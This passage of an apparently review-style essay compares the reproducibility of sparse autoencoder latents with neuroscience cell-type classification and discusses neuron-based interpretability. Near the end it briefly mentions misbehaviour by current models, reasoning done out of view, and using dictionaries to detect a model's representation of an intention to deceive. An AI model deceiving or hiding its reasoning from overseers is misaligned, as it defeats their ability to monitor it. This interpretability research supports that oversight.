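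That interpretation needs a null control. SAE training commonly starts each latent's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction. Two untrained SAEs initialized this way would score 100% on this measure, because both assignments would use the same numbers. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same index in both dictionaries, such as latent 2782 with latent 2782. This is very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. If they did, some of the agreement may come from those initial weights.

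Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on less data than the reference will converge on its latents as their training data increases, but they assume that all the best solutions contain the same features. If the best solutions contained different features, there would be no unique set for the SAEs to converge on, however much data was added.

Studies disagree about which SAE designs are most reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs trained with an activity penalty, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, 0.3% of latents were unstable in an SAE with an activity penalty, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE with about the same number of active latents. But the SAE with the penalty explained less of the variance (0.83 against 0.89).

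Latents that never fire may explain part of the conflict, according to a discussion cited in *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026). A dead latent may stay close to its random starting direction and so have no counterpart in another run. The result then depends on how many latents die and whether researchers count them.

Jedryszek and Crook's weight penalty, which also improved steering, raised the strictly shared portion of live latents from under 2% to about 35% across three seeds on a small Pythia model. However, it left only about 1,700 of 16,384 latents alive in the SAE they used for steering, so the number of shared latents rose from fewer than 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with a smaller dictionary would gain much of the same benefit.

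These studies mostly compare runs of the same design with different seeds. The field lacks a comparison of the latents that different designs find in the same activations. Buccino and colleagues' test of six spike sorters on one recording is a closer parallel to that comparison.

### Matching what latents do

Two latents with the same direction can still behave differently. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents may have a direction similarity of 1 and never be active on the same input. They measure co-activation as

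$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2 \, \sum_t v_t^2}}$$

where $u_t$ and $v_t$ are the two latents' activities on input $t$. If the model's later layers acted linearly, the similarity between the effects of ablating the two latents would be $\rho$ times the similarity of their directions after those layers had transformed them. Two latents with identical directions but a co-activation of 0.5 would then have effects with a similarity of only 0.5.

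Splitting also makes one-to-one matching misleading. If one SAE has a single latent for a property and another divides the property equally among three, the single latent's co-activation with each of the three is $\sqrt{1/3}$, or about 0.58. With a threshold of 0.7, none of them would count as a match, even though together they cover the property completely. Suvorikova and colleagues instead let a latent distribute its share of the total activity over several counterparts, in this case a third to each.

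Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested effects directly in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. He ablated a latent, separately ablated its match in an SAE trained from another seed, and compared the changes $\delta$ and $\delta'$ in the model's output:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A matched pair of latents passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. A pair would just pass if ablating one latent changed the output in the same direction as ablating the other, but by half as much. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents.

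In the setting with the lowest share, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7 still failed. Splitting did not explain most of the failures, since replacing the match with a weighted combination of all of the other SAE's latents raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560. Li found that comparing what two latents add to the activations, which depends on when and how strongly they fire as well as on their directions, predicted the outcome better than comparing directions and encoder weights alone. The percentages may differ for language models, but a researcher who wants to claim that an ablation result replicates could run the same test there.

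### Features in different models

Researchers cannot directly compare directions from two models, because each model has its own coordinates and often a different number of dimensions. They can instead give both models the same text and check whether a latent in one is active in the same places in the text as a latent in the other, as Bricken and colleagues did for their Arabic-script latent.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) report in *SharedSAE* that matching separately trained SAEs in this way has paired only a minority of latents. They instead trained one dictionary for four models from different developers: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but latent 500, for example, is supposed to mean the same thing in all four. During training, each model's latent activities must help reconstruct the other models'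 activations as well as its own.

The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. Its latents' activities correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of separate SAEs whose latents were matched afterwards. Ognev and colleagues measured these correlations with each model's active latents selected separately, because selecting them jointly would have forced some agreement.

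The result shows that one dictionary can describe four models well, but training rewarded the agreement. The consensus classification that the Allen Institute built from two mouse brain atlases has the same limitation. Training a separate SAE on each model gives a less favourable but more independent test of whether the models share features. Even in that test, a correlation may come from the text. Two latents that respond to the word "Paris" will be active together whether or not the two models use the information in the same way.

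### How much separate teams have replicated

Several teams have independently found that SAEs change with the random seed, so this general result is well replicated. Gerasimov and colleagues also replicated Heap and colleagues' finding about labels in random networks when they tested GPT-2.

Brzozowski and Chung re-examined another group's claim that archetypal SAEs, which build their directions from the centres of clusters in the data, are more stable than ordinary ones. They point out that every run in the original comparison started with the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training. When they gave the runs different random starts on a small Pythia model, the archetypal dictionaries ended about 0.35 apart in cosine distance, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

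These are useful replications of findings about methods, but none tests whether two organizations, each using its own code, text and criteria, would find the same latents in one model, label them the same way and get the same results from ablating them. None is equivalent to the International Brain Laboratory's ten-laboratory experiment, although copying a model's weights is much easier than standardizing surgery on mice.

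Teams also share many of their tools. For example, Jedryszek and Crook used SAEBench's training defaults or evaluations, as did Ghosh and colleagues. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but it can also cause separate teams to make the same mistake. The ten neuroscience laboratories had a similar weakness because one automatic program sorted all their spikes.

### Stable artefacts

A latent that reappears under every seed is robust to the randomness in training, but it may still depend on the data. For example, exact principal component analysis has no random start, so it gives the same directions every time it is run on the same data. Yet most of those directions changed when Peng and colleagues used different text.

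Runs can also agree because they started from the same seed, which researchers comparing them may not know. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed. They warn that this probably explains some of the positive results in a study that used the collection to match latents between neighbouring layers.

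Runs with different seeds usually share the same text and training objective. If every recipe in the text includes a list of measurements, each SAE may learn a single direction for recipes and measurement lists, even if the model represents them separately. An SAE might also capture a regularity in the text that the model's later layers never use. New seeds would reproduce both mistakes. Different text could expose the false combination, and ablation could help show whether the model uses the direction.

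Conversely, SAEs can give unstable results even when they find the true features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with only 80 true features. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true directions, but the full dictionaries had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other because the spare latents differed between runs.

A wrong label can also replicate. If two teams use the same language model to describe a latent from the text that activates it, they may get the same wrong description. Similarly, mouse atlases repeated the name Sncg until researchers compared the cells it named with those of other species.

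## Whether independent measurements pick out the same categories

When researchers repeat an analysis on new data, they can repeat its mistakes, as mouse researchers did with the name Sncg. Checking the results with a different kind of measurement is a harder test. If researchers group neurons by the genes they express and find that the neurons in each group also share a shape, a position or a way of firing, the match is evidence that the groups are more than a product of the clustering algorithm, because those properties were not used to form them. French and colleagues relied on this reasoning when they checked that matched clusters from two atlases lay close together in the brain.

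The evidence is weaker when both properties have an obvious common cause. Large neurons tend to produce large spikes, so a group of cells chosen for their size will also stand out in electrical recordings, even if the size cutoff is an arbitrary 15 micrometres. A good test uses a property that an arbitrary group would be unlikely to have.

### Cells that keep their distance

Neuroscientists have such a property for retinal ganglion cells, the neurons that send the eye's output to the brain. *Retinal self-organization* reports that mice have more than 40 types of them. Different types respond to different aspects of the image, such as light switching on or off, and an animal would have blind spots if the cells of one type left gaps. Cells of the same type are therefore spaced fairly regularly, in a pattern called a mosaic. The review *Neuronal Migration and Lamination in the Vertebrate Retina*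 credits Wässle and Riemann with showing this for several kinds of retinal cell in cats and monkeys. The dendrites of same-type cells, the branches that receive signals, often also divide up the retina with little or no overlap, which is called tiling.

Cells of different types lie at random positions relative to one another. *Four alpha ganglion cell types in mouse retina* explains that spacing can therefore help show whether a group of cells is one type, several types or part of a type.

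The usual measure is the density recovery profile. The researcher draws rings around every cell in the group, counts the other cells in each ring, and divides by the ring's area. If the cells are placed at random, the density is about the same in every ring. In a mosaic, the inner rings are nearly empty. *Spatial distribution and functional integration of displaced retinal ganglion cells* reports this pattern for 281 cells in one retina. Researchers had provisionally identified the cells as a type called M2 from the proteins they contained. Their exclusion zone had an effective radius of 65.8 micrometres.

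Merging two types by mistake puts cells into the inner rings. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the group belongs to a second type, and each type has an empty zone of the same size. Inside the zone, a cell can have neighbours only of the other type, so the density there, as a share of the group's overall density, is

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{near}}}{\rho} = 2f(1-f)$$

This value is 0 for a single type, 0.18 if 10% of the cells belong to the second type, and 0.5 for an even mixture. The formula for refractory-period violations contains the same $f(1-f)$ factor, because the exclusion zone separates cells of one type in space much as the refractory period separates one neuron's spikes in time.

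Splitting a type by mistake is harder to detect this way. If a researcher randomly assigns half the cells of one type to a false second type, each half still has empty inner rings but also has holes where the other half's cells are. Two measures can reveal the holes. The regularity index divides the average distance to the nearest neighbour by the standard deviation of that distance. It is about 1.9 for random positions and higher for a mosaic. The coverage factor multiplies the density of cells by the area of one cell's dendrites. With 50 cells per square millimetre and 0.02 square millimetres per cell, the factor is 1, so the dendrites could just cover the retina. A false half of that type would have a factor of 0.5.

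*A melanopsin ganglion cell subtype forms a dorsal retinal mosaic* applies all three measures to ganglion cells that project to the supraoptic nucleus, a small area in the hypothalamus. Researchers had labelled these cells by injections into the brain, so the definition did not depend on where the cells lay in the retina. The cells' dendrites overlapped with those of other cells in the broader M1 group but not with one another, which supports treating the cells as a separate type. Their mosaic covers only the upper part of the retina, so a type can pass the test without covering the whole retina.

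In the study of alpha cells, three of the four types showed clear repulsion between cells with the same markers. This is good evidence that none of the three is a mixture of types. It is weaker evidence that none is part of a larger type, because cells in one half of a wrongly divided type would also repel each other. The researchers could not test the fourth type because identifying it required three markers at once, which made the data too noisy.

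*Diversification of multipotential postmitotic mouse retinal ganglion cell precursors into discrete types* reports excellent agreement between retinal cell types defined by genes, shape and responses to light, as far as researchers have compared them. It notes that variation may be continuous in some other parts of the nervous system.

### Types that blend into each other

In the cortex, one of the harder cases, researchers can measure several properties of the same neuron with a method called Patch-seq. They attach a glass pipette to the cell, inject current, and record how it fires. They use the same pipette to fill the cell with a dye that later reveals its shape, and to draw out its contents so they can sequence the messenger RNA. They can then check whether neurons with similar gene expression also have similar shapes and firing patterns.

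Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2021) compared the gene expression, shape and electrical behaviour of neurons in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*. The broad families, such as *Pvalb*, *Sst* and *Vip* interneurons, differed clearly in shape and electrical behaviour. Within a family, neighbouring gene-expression types often had no clear boundary, and their shapes and electrical properties changed gradually with gene expression.

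Such a gradient can make arbitrary types look well supported. Suppose neurons have a gene score $g$ spread evenly from 0 to 1, and their spikes narrow steadily from 0.8 milliseconds at one end to 0.4 at the other. A researcher who divides them at 0.5 gets two types with average widths of 0.7 and 0.5 milliseconds. With enough cells, the difference will be highly significant. But neurons with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 differ by only 0.008 milliseconds. To test for a boundary, the researcher could fit

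$$w = a + b\,g + c\,T$$

where $w$ is spike width and $T$ is 0 for one type and 1 for the other. If $c$ is near zero, the type label adds nothing to the gene score. (If the true relation is curved, the fit has to allow for that, or $c$ may be non-zero without any boundary.)

Neuroscientists who favour discrete types can reply that missing RNA and incompletely recovered branches blur the boundaries. They can also cite Yao and colleagues, who describe types as attractors, stable states that a cell's gene regulation tends to settle into. If so, intermediate cells should be rare. Those who favour continua can point out that noise in gene expression does not explain why electrical properties change gradually along with gene expression. Both sides can accept distinct families with continuous variation inside some of them, which is how Scala and colleagues summarized their results.

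Other measurements of the motor cortex also support some divisions more than others. Yao and colleagues found 116 cell types from RNA, 42 from DNA methylation (chemical marks that tend to be sparse on active genes), and 33 from open chromatin (stretches of DNA that proteins can reach). When they combined the data, two computational methods each gave 56 types. The RNA data covered more than 500,000 cells and the methylation data fewer than 10,000, so the lower counts do not refute the finer RNA types. The 56 types are not fully independent confirmation either, because the researchers measured the properties in different cells and matched them by assuming that active genes have less methylation and more open chromatin.

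Anatomy gives a more independent check. Researchers traditionally thought that the motor cortex lacked layer 4, until anatomical studies found neurons there with layer 4's typical connections. Yao and colleagues found two RNA clusters with layer 4 marker genes. These clusters made up at least 18% of the excitatory neurons in each dataset, and other methods placed cells with these markers at the expected depth. In another case, four of their clusters corresponded to three known cell types that send axons to different targets in the thalamus and medulla. The axon targets therefore support dividing these cells, but not necessarily into four types.

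### Other ways to measure a feature

Besides an SAE's training data, researchers have several sources of evidence about the model, none of them fully independent of the SAE:

| Measurement | What it adds | What it shares with the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on held-out text | A test on text that did not shape the latent | The latent itself and the model's activations |
| Probes trained on labels | Categories that people chose | The activations |
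| Another decomposition method | Different assumptions about how activations are organized | The activations, and often the text |
| The model's weights | What earlier and later layers can do with a direction | Only the model |

Held-out text is the easiest independent data to obtain. In a comparison of SAEs on four language models, Suvorikova and colleagues selected latents using one set of documents and measured how well they matched across seeds on another. In larger dictionaries, latents with little activity on the first set accounted for a substantial part of the mismatch on the second. They estimated uncertainty by resampling whole documents because tokens from the same document, like neurons from the same mouse, are not independent.

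Latents can also respond to the same text even though their directions differ. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which proposes a form of sparse coding as an alternative to SAEs, describes a latent whose matches in two other runs had direction similarities of only 0.65 and 0.79, but the text that activated it most strongly showed the same pattern in all three runs. A similarity threshold of 0.7 would have rejected the first match. This is a single chosen example, but it shows why researchers should compare both the directions of latents and the text that activates them.

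Two decomposition methods are more informative together if they make different assumptions. Where an SAE applies one dictionary to every activation vector, *From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), which divides the activation space into regions and describes a vector by its region's centre plus a few directions of local variation:

$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z$$

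Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, $W_k$ contains its local directions, and $z$ gives the position along them. The study compares an MFA of about 8,000 regions with published SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. If an MFA region and an SAE latent pick out the same passages, the match cannot be due to the assumption that features come from one global dictionary, but it could still be due to a regularity in the text.

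Another check is to compare different sets of labels. Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary for GPT-2 Small from three attributes. They also tried a set of attributes that could in principle express more, and the resulting dictionary learned to approximate the same directions as the first. This is modest evidence that the three attributes describe the model and not just the researchers' first choice, though the same researchers chose both sets and used the same activations. The SAEs in the study often split what seemed to be a single concept into many latents, and the researchers reproduced this splitting in toy models.

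The model's weights come closest to an independent measurement, because a researcher can use them to predict what a component will respond to before seeing it respond. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) does this for neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. An attention head scores earlier tokens and divides the results by a total that depends on the whole text. For some heads, this total hardly varies within one kind of text, so the researchers estimated it from a sample and treated it as fixed. The amount each earlier token adds to a neuron's input then depends only on the token and its distance, and the weights show which tokens raise or lower that input. The researchers used this method to find a neuron that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

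A similar check might work for SAE latents. If a latent represents British spelling, its direction should line up with the output of earlier neurons that detect British words and with the input weights of later neurons that make those words more likely. Researchers would compare these alignments with those of random directions and similar latents. Goel and colleagues used connections between latents to predict which latents would steer a model, but those connections came from the same learned dictionary. Connections to the model's own neurons would be a more independent test.

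### Larger dictionaries and finer latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes to test researchers' earlier hope that a large enough SAE would find a model's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). They trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and also used two published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

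To test completeness, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the smaller SAE has no latent for blue, adding one should improve its reconstruction. If it already reconstructs a blue component of strength 2, a second blue latent brings the total to 4 and makes the reconstruction worse. When they added latents from an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768, those with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve reconstruction, and more similar ones tended to worsen it.

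The larger dictionaries therefore captured information that the smaller ones had missed, and also divided up information that the smaller ones already had. The researchers moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding the new latents and swapping the overlapping ones. On average, both kinds of change improved the reconstruction.

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. A small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, and describe the same square with one. Training favours the single latent even if the model represents colour and shape separately. If blue and square are perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1, using two latents gives an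 activity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent pointing halfway between them would have an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, which gives a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.

To look for latents that combine simpler features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" broke down a latent for Einstein into components such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A meta-SAE would return components for any set of directions, but these components resembled latents in smaller SAEs, which is more convincing evidence that the original latents are combinations. Even so, later layers of the model might respond to the whole combination, for example to recall relativity, in which case "Einstein" would also be a unit that the model uses.

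Leask and colleagues doubt that larger SAEs will yield a canonical set of features and are unsure whether one exists. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. Biologists can sometimes use a mosaic or an axon's target to decide how finely to divide cells into types, but a researcher comparing SAE sizes by reconstruction has no such outside evidence.

### Single neurons as an alternative

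The number of neurons in a model does not depend on the researcher's settings, so interpretable neurons would avoid part of this problem. But interpretability researchers had largely given up on neurons. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that a 2023 project at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

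In October 2026 Cammarata argued that these results came from weak tools and poor network designs. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, were easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained the network with newer design features, keeping its size and data the same, 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly easy to interpret. In the smaller versions a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

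Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% have jobs that researchers do not yet understand. Cammarata thinks that many neurons look polysemantic because they grew outwards from one idea. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A strict judge could call these unrelated, so the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

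The companion study by Tigges and colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons predict anything new. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a language model used it to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy because random text seldom resembles what a neuron detects, much like ranking a cell cluster against the whole brain. A harder test used the descriptions to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. A vague or mistaken description would be unlikely to produce such text. The descriptions were most accurate for strong activations, which also had most of the effect on the model.

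In a November 2026 study from a research programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output. A neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. They found that neurons seldom add two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A single neuron's output can therefore be readable even if the neuron isn't a complete unit of knowledge.

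Other results limit how far these findings extend. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. In a post, inneratom-ai reports a control on two other models of this kind. Neurons in the subnetworks looked unusually selective, but they looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead of the router, so much of their apparent cleanness came from the sorting. The control has not yet been run on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of subnetwork depends much less on the token. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image model, neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components. This is compatible with Cammarata's view that older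 designs are messier, but it shows that a network's neurons are not always clean.

### What clean neurons mean for SAEs

Arora and colleagues compared neurons and SAE latents directly on Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to continue phrases such as "The parents" with a verb that agrees with the subject. They ranked components by their estimated contribution, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activity. If $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, the quality of the selected set is

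$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{selected}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

For example, if the preference is 4 in the full model, 3.8 with only the selected components and 0.5 with none, the score is (3.8 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.94. About 200 neurons came close to the ideal score of 1, and removing them nearly eliminated the preference. Reaching a similar score took at least as many SAE latents.

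Earlier researchers had reached the opposite conclusion partly because they measured the MLP's output, after its weights have mixed the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues measured each neuron before this mixing, they needed about a hundredth as many components. A better way to estimate contributions closed the remaining gap. The test sentences followed simple templates, so the result may not hold for harder tasks.

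They also repeated Lindsey and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder study, in which a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons. This is one of the best examples of two methods finding the same category. However, the shared category is a step in the computation, and researchers could agree on that step without agreeing on individual latents or neurons.

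These results weaken the case for SAEs trained on MLP neurons. Analyzing neurons directly requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error. Each neuron is also a meaningful axis in the computation, because the model applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. The residual stream has no such axes. In principle, an engineer could rotate it and adjust the surrounding weights without changing the model's output. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Another is that a method for decomposing a model's weights found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, researchers may still need SAEs or something similar to interpret the residual stream,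 even if they can interpret neurons directly.

There can also be too many neurons for a useful summary. By inneratom-ai's measure, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token. A dictionary that described the same token with a few hundred latents might be useful even if every neuron had one clear meaning.

### Real variables or useful tools

Researchers who think features are real variables can treat the failures of SAEs as problems with a young method. They can point out that neuroscientists have recognized retinal ganglion cells as a class for a century but compiled inventories of their types only in the last few decades, as measurements improved. Leask and colleagues' results fit this view fairly well. A small dictionary should miss features if there are more features than latents, and the blue-square example shows a flaw in the training objective that a better method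 might correct. Unstable latents that share a subspace might be poor descriptions of something stable.

Others judge a decomposition by how useful it is. For them, "Einstein" and "scientist plus Germany plus famous person" can both be correct descriptions, and the choice depends on the task. Hu and colleagues note that SAE features are not the only way to decompose a model's activity, and cite evidence that the algorithm a model uses can stay fairly constant across training and scale while the components that implement it change. The stable object might therefore be the algorithm rather than its components.

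This second view still requires evidence, since a tool has to do better than simpler alternatives. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons this way in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did. Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards practical uses. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team once focused on fully decomposing models into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 18 months. The reasons include misbehaviour by current models and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down. These reasons concern urgency and don't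 settle whether features are real.

The difference matters most when researchers want to rule something out. A dictionary can be useful for finding examples of deception even if it misses half of them. But to conclude that a model is not representing an intention to deceive, researchers need a dictionary that covers every way the model might represent one, which is something close to the complete inventory that realists hope for. Success on known examples does not establish that coverage.

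Several tests could help decide between the two views:

| Test | Would favour real variables | Would favour the tool view |
|---|---|---|
| Train larger and larger dictionaries | New latents stop appearing and old ones stop splitting | Splitting continues at every size |
| Apply methods with different assumptions | They converge on the same categories as they improve | Equally accurate methods keep disagreeing |
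| Predict which neurons read a direction | Latents do much better than nearby directions | Nearby directions do just as well |
| Compare performance across tasks | One dictionary is best for most tasks | The best dictionary changes with the task |

On the first test, the evidence so far favours the tool view, but it comes from SAEs whose training rewards combinations. The second and third tests would be more decisive because they use evidence from outside the SAE. Results may also differ between features, as they do between the retina and the cortex. A model might represent a text's language as one of several distinct states but its politeness as a matter of degree. Researchers could test this by moving an activation in small, equal steps from one category to another. If the model's output changes abruptly, and near the same point for many different texts, the boundary is in the model itself.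 If the output changes steadily, the boundary between "polite" and "rude" latents probably comes from the SAE or the researcher.
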